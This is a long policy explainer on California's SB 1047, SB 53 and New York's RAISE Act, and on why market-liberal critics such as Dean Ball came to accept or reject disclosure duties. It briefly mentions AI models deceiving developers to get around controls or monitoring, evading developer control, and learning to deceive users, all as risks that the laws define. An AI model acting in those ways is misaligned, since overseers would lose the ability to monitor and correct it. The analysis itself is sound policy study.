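# Why free-market critics of California's SB 1047 split over the AI transparency laws that followed

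## SB 1047, the laws that followed it, and the free-market critics

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have made the companies training the largest AI models legally responsible for keeping those models from causing mass deaths or very large economic damage. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, both houses of the legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Two narrower laws followed. Newsom signed California's SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating a rewrite, which takes effect in January 2027. In their final form, both laws mainly require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish how they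 deal with catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state.

Many market-liberal analysts opposed SB 1047 but disagreed about the laws that followed it. Market-liberal here means policy writers who argue from free markets and limited government, whether or not they call themselves libertarian. Some accepted the new duties, some accepted the duties but wanted Congress rather than the states to impose them, and some continued to oppose any law directed at AI developers. Much of their argument depends on what each text contains, and the four texts (SB 1047, SB 53, and RAISE before and after its rewrite) differ a good deal.

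### SB 1047 and its veto

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A computing operation is a single step of arithmetic, and the number used in training is a rough measure of a model's scale. The bill also covered a large model that someone had fine-tuned, or trained further, at a cost above $10 million.

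SB 1047 addressed extreme harms. It defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that did, with little human oversight, what would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted.

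Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to promptly shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill forbade the developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. This report calls that rule the unreasonable-risk ban.

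"Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, roughly the care that a sensible person would take in the same position. The bill told courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of firms with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. It described these four factors as relevant but not conclusive, so a developer that did well on all of them could still lose in court.

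The bill also required each developer, from January 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general, and could not retaliate against employees or contractors who took safety concerns to the state. Operators of very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve changes to the bill's thresholds. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum fines would be $100 million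 and $300 million.

Critics who wrote in February 2024 and critics who wrote that August were criticising rather different versions of SB 1047. An early draft analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee depended on whether a model had a "hazardous capability", and it counted capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had modified the model. Later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed amendments that removed the "limited duty exemption", which freed developers from most duties if they could show in advance that a model was safe enough. Those amendments also set audits to begin in 2028, a date the final bill moved to 2026.

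Newsom's veto message agreed with part of the critics' case. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering where people deployed them, and warned that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and then assembled a group of experts to propose it.

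### What SB 53 lost on the way

The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, published its final report in June 2025. The report emphasized disclosure, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January, and the report gave the bill a direction that the governor had already endorsed.

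Legislators narrowed SB 53 further over the summer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes they made to answer opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the computing threshold. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and exempted reasonable, good-faith statements from the ban on misleading statements. The attorney general could no longer adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Instead, the Department of Technology could only send recommendations to the legislature. Companies would give the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for models they use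 only internally, instead of publishing those assessments.

SB 53's audit clause was modest even before it was removed. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill version by version, records that audits would have begun in January 2030. Auditors would have judged whether a developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, but not whether the protocol was any good. The attorney general would have received a high-level summary.

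Changes to the definition of a reportable incident drew less notice. Under SB 1047, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, was an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". Theft of weights or loss of control over a model qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. No injury is required if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

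The remaining requirements are a safety framework and a reporting duty. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model, and large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments. The law does not prescribe safeguards or forbid any release. It is therefore a transparency-only law, except that a large developer must also "comply with" its own framework and can be fined for a breach. A company that publishes a promise to withhold a dangerous model must keep that promise, at least until it amends the framework and publishes its reasons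 within 30 days.

The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, which is narrower than summaries suggest. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still publish, and must report incidents, but the clause sets no fine if it fails to.

### RAISE as passed and RAISE as amended

New York's bill reached nearly the same result in a different way. Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. Gounardes announced its passage through the State Senate on 12 June 2025 in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025). He compared AI without safety rules to a car without seatbelts or airbags.

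Supporters tended to describe New York's RAISE Act as a disclosure measure. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a sympathetic close reading, calls it "centrally a transparency bill", and *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, from the AI politics news site Transformer, calls it "primarily" one. The text as passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), goes beyond disclosure. Under a heading about transparency requirements, it obliges a large developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and forbids the developer from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. Transformer explained the ban as applying where a company's own tests find an unreasonable risk, but the text has no such limit. A company whose tests found nothing could still have broken the law if deploying its model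 created an unreasonable risk.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, classifies this ban as "strict liability", which overstates it. Strict liability means being liable for harm regardless of how careful one was, whereas this ban depends on whether the risk was unreasonable. Even so, the version of RAISE passed in June kept the release ban that California had removed, so an analyst who accepted SB 53 because it left release decisions to companies had good reason to reject that version of RAISE.

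Hochul had related reasons. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, which said the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the June text on 19 December 2025 because the legislature had agreed to change it. The Assembly passed the amendments on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the new text repeals the entire June 2025 article and replaces it.

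New York's replacement copies SB 53's definitions, framework and transparency report almost word for word, and drops the release ban. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their owners, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the running costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. That office can also write rules, a power that SB 53 does not give to California's agency. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the rules may add reporting or publication requirements, and that New York's act, unlike California's, does not protect whistleblowers.

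| | SB 1047 (vetoed, September 2024) | SB 53 (in force January 2026) | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | RAISE as amended (in force January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, plus costly fine-tunes | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of such models with over $100 million in total compute spending; universities exempt for research | Same lines as SB 53; universities exempt for research |
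| Duty of care or release ban | Both | Neither, but large developers must follow their own framework | Safeguards duty and release ban | Neither, but large developers must follow their own framework |
| Audits | Yearly, from January 2026 | None | None | None |
| Publication | Redacted safety protocol and audit report | Safety framework (large developers); transparency report for each model (all) | Redacted safety protocol | Same as SB 53 |
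| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents | No protection in the act | No protection in the act |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, where a violation causes harm or imminent threat | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
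| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Source | California Legislature | AGORA | New York State Senate | DWT, Morrison Foerster |

New York's definition now uses revenue instead of spending, which reduces the duties of some AI developers. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, which it thought was doing large training runs without revenue. RAISE as passed would have applied in full to a firm like that, but the amended version puts it under the lighter set of duties, as SB 53 does.

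### Critics of different drafts

Several published accounts of these laws describe provisions that are not in the version they discuss, and most of these errors come from an earlier draft. The New York State Senate's earlier print of RAISE, version A, required an annual independent audit and protected employees who reported dangers. The legislature passed version B, which contains neither provision. Yet the Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* criticises the act for mandating annual independent safety reviews. It also gives the threshold for critical harm as 100 million people seriously hurt, but the threshold in both versions is 100 people. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, a law firm's client alert about the signing, lists the same audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute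 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly reports that the final act leaves out the audit and the whistleblower clause of earlier drafts. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that SB 53 gives whistleblower protection to contractors, although legislators removed them from the bill before the final vote.

Commentators also disagree about the size of RAISE's fines. Some articles give them as a share of a model's compute cost, others as $10 million and $30 million. Versions A and B both use the dollar figures. SB 1047 set fines as a share of compute cost, and at its rates the two methods give the same fines for a model that cost $100 million to train. For a model that cost $1 billion, a first fine under SB 1047's formula could reach $100 million, compared with $10 million in RAISE as passed and $1 million in the law New York ended up with.

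An objection to an audit mandate does not apply to a law without one, so the meaning of each critic's verdict depends on which draft the critic was judging, and when. Some analysts who look inconsistent between 2024 and 2026 were judging different texts. That does not explain the whole split, because several of them read the final laws closely and still reached opposite conclusions.

### Who the analysts are

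Dean Ball was a research fellow in 2024 at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, and wrote some of the earliest detailed criticism of SB 1047 in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. In 2025 he worked for several months at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. He also proposed a federal disclosure law that year.

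Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government. He is best known for the idea of "permissionless innovation", the view that people should be free to try new technologies without official permission and that the law should deal with harms as they appear. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies and light regulation. Jennifer Huddleston covers technology policy at the Cato Institute, the best-known libertarian think tank in Washington. The Reason Foundation, also libertarian, publishes policy research and *Reason* magazine.

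Brian Chau ran the Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that campaigned against restrictions on AI, and writes the newsletter *From the New World*. Van Lindberg is a lawyer who specialises in open-source software. Both joined Ball in 2024 to draft a federal bill against laws like SB 1047.

Industry lobbies opposed the same bills, often with the same arguments, but they belong in a separate category because a trade association speaks for members who would pay the cost of complying. It can drop its opposition once amendments reduce that cost. For example, the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet as opposed "unless amended". The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to revise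 their positions after the latest cuts to the bill. One frontier developer, Anthropic, supported it.

In New York, Transformer reported that the technology trade groups NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress had urged Hochul to veto RAISE. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Some of its Facebook advertisements said that RAISE would hurt startups and supplied a form letter to the governor. Bores, the Assembly sponsor, said venture capital groups in California had declined to offer detailed edits to his early drafts and later paid to kill the bill. His stake in the bill is a reason to discount his account somewhat, but the spending figures come from disclosure and advertising records.

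Similar arguments in a lobby's letter and a think tank's paper do not prove that either borrowed from the other. The lobbying money also doesn't affect whether the arguments are right.

### What the critics objected to in 2024

The complaint with the broadest appeal was that the standards were vague. Ball argued that a developer could not know beforehand whether it had complied, because there was no settled way to tell whether a general-purpose model might enable a catastrophe. Nearly every central duty in SB 1047 rests on the word "reasonable" or "appropriate". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes as thezvi and defended the bill, replied in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care is the default standard in common law, that developers would not have to "prove" anything, and that the bill did not require them to prevent all harm. He described the legal standard correctly, but this does not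 fully answer Ball. Courts decide what is "reasonable" from past cases and industry custom, and in 2024 there were no court decisions about catastrophic AI harm and only a few companies with safety protocols to compare. The same worry applied to New York's RAISE Act. Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much of RAISE would depend on how the attorney general chose to read "reasonable".

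Chau, Ball and Lindberg objected to making developers responsible for what other people do with a model. SB 1047 covered harms a model "materially enabled", which includes harms that a criminal commits with its help. The final bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harms from combining a model with other software if the model contributed nothing material. RAISE moved further in the critics' direction between versions, and the text that passed is considerably closer to ordinary negligence law than the draft. Version A attributed a third person's harm to the developer if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". Version B, which passed, did so only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the third person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and a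 different design or better security could reasonably have prevented the harm.

The misuse problem was sharpest for open models, because anyone can download their published weights, alter them and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall them. In February 2024 Ball wrote that the bill would effectively outlaw new open models. Chau, writing in From the New World, called SB 1047 one of a class of "de-facto bans on open research and publishing". Legislators partly addressed this objection by limiting the final bill's shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's own control. The restriction on release still covered derivatives, including copies that strangers had altered with modest amounts of computing, so a company considering an open release would have had to judge in advance what those strangers might do. "Ban" is too strong a word for the final bill, which prohibited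 only releases that posed an unreasonable risk and left room for models too weak to enable mass harm. But the objection still largely holds for the most capable open models, which were the ones at issue.

Thierer also argued that fixed compliance costs burden the largest companies least, so detailed rules tend to protect the incumbents they target. Mowshowitz answered that a company spending less than $100 million on training had no duties under the bill apart from a small whistleblower provision. He was right about direct costs, and the thresholds in the later laws are in some respects even more generous. The risk of indirect harm is harder to dismiss, because many small firms build on open models that larger companies give away, and even firms exempt from the bill would lose out if a large company stopped releasing them.

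Another objection was that states lack the competence to regulate national security concerns. In the findings of the bill they drafted, Ball, Chau and Lindberg wrote that the expertise to do so "rests with the government of the United States". SB 1047 tried to supply expertise by reserving seats on its Board of Frontier Models for specialists in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety, open-source software and the security of critical infrastructure. A state can recruit such people, but it cannot easily get the classified intelligence that federal agencies hold about foreign weapons programmes and cyber capabilities, which is relevant to most of the harms SB 1047 covered.

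Thierer and Ball also objected to one state setting the whole country's tolerance for risk. SB 1047 defined a developer without regard to where the company was, and companies do not usually train a separate frontier model for each state. If California had forbidden a release, in practice nobody would have got the model, including people in states whose legislators had weighed the risk differently. Both versions of RAISE covered only models developed, deployed or operating in New York, but that limit excludes little when the product is on the internet. The objection applies less to a disclosure law, because publishing a safety framework in California does not keep a model from users in Texas, though a national company still has to meet each state's deadlines and definitions.

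All of these objections rested on a claim about what the law should regulate. Thierer has argued for years that it should address outcomes, such as fraud or discrimination, rather than the underlying technology, much as it punishes wire fraud without licensing telephones. SB 1047 instead attached duties to models because of their size. In his veto message, Newsom similarly objected that the bill ignored where people deployed a model, but he concluded that California needed a better law. SB 53 and both versions of RAISE also impose duties on developers according to the size of their models. An analyst who considered this objection decisive in 2024 would therefore have had the same objection to the new laws in 2025, while one who cared most about the release ban or liability for misuse would have found neither in SB 53.

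### The draft bill to bar such state laws

In 2024 Ball, Chau and Lindberg also published a draft federal bill, with a policy brief, to preempt laws like SB 1047, meaning that federal law would override state laws on the same matter. Introducing it, Chau wrote, "It is not enough to stop SB 1047", and said they had borrowed language from a bipartisan Senate roadmap on AI and from House members of both parties to attract as wide a coalition as possible. The findings section covers competitiveness, national security and access to models, and states that AI needs a cohesive and uniform approach to governance.

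The draft's liability rule was a rebuttable presumption that a user who misused a model and hurt someone else was responsible. The user could overturn it by showing that the harm came from a failure of the model, in which case the developer might bear or share the blame. The draft relied on judges to work out the harder cases. SB 1047 instead made the developer responsible for foreseeing harm.

Chau admitted one such case. He thought AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf, would have "quite different liability implications" from a standard chatbot, and he expected the common law, the existing court-made law under which people sue for carelessness, to settle the matter over time. The presumption fits when a person asks a chatbot for help with a fraud, but less well when a system takes a harmful step that its user neither asked for nor noticed. SB 1047's category of crimes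 committed by a model with little human oversight was aimed at that situation.

The draft left states free to legislate on uses, including fraud, deepfakes and AI in medicine. Chau said it did so because industries with existing state rules preferred to keep them and would fight any attempt to override them. The provisions he highlighted deal with research, publishing and liability. None mentions a duty to publish a safety protocol or report incidents, although SB 1047 contained both.

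## The case for accepting a disclosure law

Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 from early 2024. In October 2025 he published a draft federal statute that would make the largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, much as SB 53 does. He had developed the reasoning behind the draft over the intervening year, partly with a co-author who disagreed with him about SB 1047.

### Information before deliberation

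On 16 October 2024, seventeen days after Newsom's veto, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Kokotajlo was a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on governance and on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They wrote that they still disagreed about the merits of SB 1047 but agreed that nobody knew how far AI would advance in the next ten years. Some forecasters expected something like the word processor, others something like the smartphone or the internet, and others a new kind of mind more capable than people.

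Ball and Kokotajlo argued that the public knows too little about advanced AI, because a few companies now do the most advanced research and rarely publish it. Those companies say that AI policy should come from democratic deliberation, but the public cannot deliberate about systems it knows nothing about. Ball and Kokotajlo thought this ignorance could lead legislators to pass "clueless laws", or to do nothing when they should act. A company might also build a system of world-changing capability known only to its own staff and perhaps to senior officials. The two called such secrecy inconsistent with a republican form of government.

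That last worry gives a market-liberal analyst a reason to want disclosure that has little to do with trusting regulators, because officials are among the few who might know. It favours public disclosure over disclosure to an agency. SB 53 falls short of that standard for models that companies use only internally, because the state receives the risk summaries for those models in confidence.

The article proposed four measures. Under the first, a company would announce when it observed a major new capability in one of its models, using its own safety plan to decide what counted as major. It would disclose that the capability existed but not the method behind it. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

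Companies would also publish their model specifications, which set out how a model should behave and which principles its training should instil. Users could then tell a fault from a design choice, and outsiders could spot problems sooner. Ball and Kokotajlo put most weight on the democratic argument that people deserve to know a system's goals if it is going to be part of their economy and government.

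They also wanted companies to publish safety cases, which are arguments that a particular model will follow its intended goals, or at least will not cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact sensitive details, and no regulator would have to approve the argument. Scientists and the public would read and criticise it.

The authors proposed starting from SB 1047's final whistleblower protections, which they thought had "ended up reasonably close to the ideal". Ball also saw merit in the bill's transparency clauses. On the Lawfare podcast after the veto, he called transparency about safety plans a good idea for the industry and said it would help clarify what reasonable care meant.

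Each measure could be a law or a voluntary commitment, so the article did not commit Ball to supporting a statute. The state laws that followed only partly matched the article's proposals. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE as amended requires a model specification or an immediate public announcement of a new capability. The safety framework in both laws resembles a safety case, but it describes a company's general procedures and need not include an argument that a given model is safe. SB 53 protects fewer whistleblowers than SB 1047 would have, and RAISE has no whistleblower clause.

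### Companies instead of models or uses

A disclosure law has to specify who must disclose. SB 1047 based its requirements on the model, while Thierer and others wanted rules based on how people used it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed basing rules on the company. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan finished the paper before Ball joined the White House.

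They accepted that laws often rely on rough proxies, but thought training compute was becoming a poor one. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a question before answering and does better when it has more computing power to do so. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. It almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, which counted only the operations used in training.

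Counting those operations is also difficult. A company might generate training data with another model, restart a failed run from a saved checkpoint, or let a model keep learning after release. Legislators would have to decide whether the operations in each case count. If states decided differently, the same model might be covered in New York but not in California, even if both states set the same threshold.

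A law could instead apply to any model that showed a dangerous capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that this would give companies a reason not to test, since a company could avoid the law by never testing for the capability. The public currently depends on companies' own tests for most of what it knows about these capabilities.

Some risks do not come from any single model. A company could protect a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it. It could hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch one. It could also run hundreds of small models together on a task, none of them large enough to meet a law's size threshold.

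Ball and Ramakrishnan also saw problems with regulating how AI is used. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies using AI in decisions that affect people's access to jobs, loans, health care and other services. On their reading, a company might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. They thought rules on use would also come too late for a model that had learned during training to deceive people, because its users could not detect the fault and might be the ones it deceived.

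Ball and Ramakrishnan modeled their alternative on banking regulation because they thought AI developers were more like banks than drugmakers. American law approves drugs one at a time because a pill does not usually become riskier after the manufacturer ships it. It regulates many financial firms as institutions because their products keep changing and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Their sample clause covered any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or planned to in the current one.

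They considered whether companies would split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Corporate and banking law already have ways to treat linked firms as one, and with only five to ten American firms at the frontier, this would be easy to notice. They admitted that they had no very good answer for dangerous models from companies behind the frontier. If a small firm's model could help someone make a biological weapon, a rule for the biggest spenders would not cover it. Newsom's veto message had raised the same problem with SB 1047.

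A law that targets companies can be light or heavy, and someone who wanted to license AI companies could adopt the same structure. Ball and Ramakrishnan described a range from disclosure duties to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, and said they might disagree with each other about how far to go. They jointly endorsed only "meaningful transparency requirements of some kind".

SB 53 combines a compute threshold for the model with a revenue threshold for the company. Much of what companies must publish under the law concerns their own practices. Ball and Ramakrishnan had called a mixture of this general kind a sensible intermediate step.

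### The draft federal statute

Ball (2025) turned these ideas into a bill for Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. He explained it in *Be It Enacted*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

The draft leaves liability to the common law. Under the draft, a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an AI system should consider how the developer distributed the model, for example as downloadable weights or as a service on its own computers. The court should also consider who had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. The draft creates no presumption and leaves the burden of proof unchanged. A company that had released open weights could argue that it had no control over a copy that someone else had altered, but the judge could reject that argument.

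Ball thus dropped the presumption against users that appeared in his 2024 draft with Chau and Lindberg, describing a "change of heart regarding the common law." In October 2025 he thought existing law would serve well for a few years and perhaps much longer, although a healthy AI industry might eventually need profound changes to it. He added that Section 230, the statute that shields internet services from much liability for what their users post, had not given AI companies the same protection. On this view, a new law on "accountability" would mostly repeat duties that courts already enforce. Ramakrishnan and Ball had disagreed about whether AI regulation should displace liability law or harness it, and their joint paper cites Ball's manuscript on private governance and an article by Ramakrishnan as differing views on the question.

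The first disclosure duty concerns model specifications. It applies to developers of language models made primarily for children, and to any developer whose products minors might foreseeably use and whose service averages at least 25 million American users a month. The specification must state the principles behind the system's behaviour, any rules that no user can override, which instructions take priority when they conflict, and how the company uses the document in training. Companies must keep every earlier version available and explain what changed. A separate annex must describe protections for minors, including measures to prevent sexual content and assistance with self-harm, and how the company checks users' ages.

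The second duty requires a safety framework from any developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the preceding 36 months. That averages about $333 million a year, so the draft would cover smaller firms than the sample clause in Ball's paper with Ramakrishnan. The framework must set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, describe the company's tests and safeguards, and include criteria for stopping training or release. It must also cover the security of unreleased weights, the company's internal use of its models, and when it will bring in outside evaluators.

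Ball set different thresholds because the two documents suit different businesses. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, probably has enough users to need a behaviour document but spends too little on research to need a risk document. Safe Superintelligence is the reverse case. Ball thought the public had an obvious interest in how that company was approaching risk, but saw no point in requiring a behaviour document for a product that nobody could use. SB 53 puts Safe Superintelligence under its lighter duties, so Ball's draft is stricter on this point.

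Ball's draft also defines catastrophic risk in terms he had once mocked. In *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he called SB 1047's references to models that commit crimes on their own and weights that "escape" from data centres "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". Eighteen months later, his draft covered models that evade their developer's control or, with little human involvement, do what would be a serious crime if a person did it.

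Ball had come to believe there was enough real-world evidence that frontier systems could meaningfully help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology, though he still did not claim to know how large the danger was or when it would arrive. His definition goes further than the evidence he cited, which concerns people using AI to do harm. His position changed less than the difference in language suggests, because his 2024 complaint was also about the duty attached to the risk. The SB 1047 draft he criticised required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that their models had no hazardous capability, and Ball thought nobody could guarantee that about a general-purpose tool. His own draft would only require a company to say how it looked for such capabilities and what it would do if it found one.

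The draft is weaker than the state laws on incident reporting because it sets no deadline for reporting an incident to the government. A company's framework must include "external-reporting commitments", but the company writes them. The draft also has no section on whistleblower protection, which Ball and Kokotajlo had called essential a year earlier.

The last main provision is a three-year learning period during which states may not impose new obligations on AI developers concerning algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health, to the extent that those obligations regulate how developers build, test or release models. States keep their general laws on fraud, privacy and civil rights, and may still regulate how schools, doctors or state agencies use AI. The federal disclosure duties, unlike the limits on states, are permanent.

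Ball described the aim as stopping states from making developers change their systems simply to serve customers there. The text of the draft is narrower, barring "new" state rules on pricing, discrimination, disclosure and mental health. It would plausibly reach the publication duties in SB 53, though it is unclear whether duties that California had enacted a few weeks earlier would count as new. It does not cover bans on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Read literally, the draft would displace the part of the state laws that Ball had adopted and leave a state free to pass the part he most disliked, although a court might still find that a release ban conflicted with the federal scheme.

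### Disclosure as the price of preemption

Ball wrote that his two disclosure duties were as light a burden as anyone could hope for in exchange for three years of preemption. He said most frontier developers already wrote safety documents of this kind, and many companies had some form of model specification, although only OpenAI published its own. He added that the few firms subject to both duties were among the best-resourced organisations in the history of business.

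He saw the benefit as relief from a large and unpredictable body of state law. That August, in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?*, he had counted more than 1,000 state AI bills introduced in 2025, most of them from lawmakers who simply wanted to do something about AI. Even if the resulting laws did not conflict, he thought their number and variety would slow the technology down.

Disclosure also suited a Congress that had not agreed on how to regulate AI. Ball acknowledged an argument by Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI policy, that preemption works best where legislators already agree on the framework that should replace state law. A bill that only required companies to disclose information would not need that agreement, and the three years would give legislators time to learn about AI.

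The bargain is less favourable to the largest developers than the word "modest" suggests, because they would take on permanent duties in return for temporary relief. Smaller developers would get the same relief without taking on any duties, unless they made products for children or had very large numbers of users.

Ball supported disclosure in 2024, before he attached it to any deal with the states, and in his October 2025 essay he argued separately that the risk was large enough to justify modest action. So he has a reason to accept a state disclosure law even if Congress never passes a federal one. An analyst who would accept disclosure only in exchange for preemption has no such reason, because only Congress can preempt state law.

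### What Ball said about SB 53 and RAISE

Ball's comments on the two state laws are favourable but limited, and some accounts overstate them. Before SB 53 passed, he told Transformer that he was about 75 percent confident it would become law by the end of September, which was a correct forecast but not an endorsement. In the same article, *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, he doubted that the bill would ease most people's worries about AI, and he did not think mandatory disclosures about biological risk would make the average American trust AI companies more. But he added that "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing", and Transformer connected the remark to the absence of coherent federal leadership on AI safety. His remark is the nearest he came to endorsing SB 53 before it passed.

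Ball's comment on New York's bill concerned its drafting. Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* (2025), a newsletter from a group that works on technology policy, quotes him calling SB 53 and its New York counterpart "technically sophisticated", with a mostly clear understanding of what developers were able to do. A critic can praise a bill in those terms and still vote against it. The newsletter appeared on 14 October 2025, two months before Hochul signed RAISE with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Ball was therefore describing the June text, which still contained the safeguards duty and the release ban. In his essay that month, he wrote that prescriptive government rules on reducing frontier risks were likely to cause more problems than they solved, which is hard to reconcile with support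 for those two provisions.

Ball's draft statute is better evidence of what he accepted. He wrote in his newsletter that its safety-framework duty built on SB 53, "a recently signed California law that many major industry actors ultimately supported". After two years of criticising state AI laws, he had approved of SB 53's central duty, though this does not mean he approved of every state enacting its own version.

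By January 2026 he was complaining, in Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), that everyone now called their bill a "transparency" mandate because it sounded gentler than regulation. One New York bill would have made developers of generative AI post the web address of every source they trained on. Another would have made health insurers hand over the "algorithms" and training data of the AI systems they used to decide coverage, which an insurer using a model from OpenAI could not do. A Missouri bill would have required anyone who shared an image made or altered with AI to label it. SB 53 and RAISE were not among his examples. His complaint is consistent with his support for requiring a short safety disclosure from a few very large companies, but it shows that he did not support every bill called a transparency mandate.

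He also claimed in that essay that his federal proposal would have preempted "almost literally every law" he had described. His October essay suggests otherwise for some of them. He wrote there that states could still bar schools from using AI in certain ways, and one of the bills he criticised in January, from Washington State, did that.

### The Reason Foundation's conditional approval

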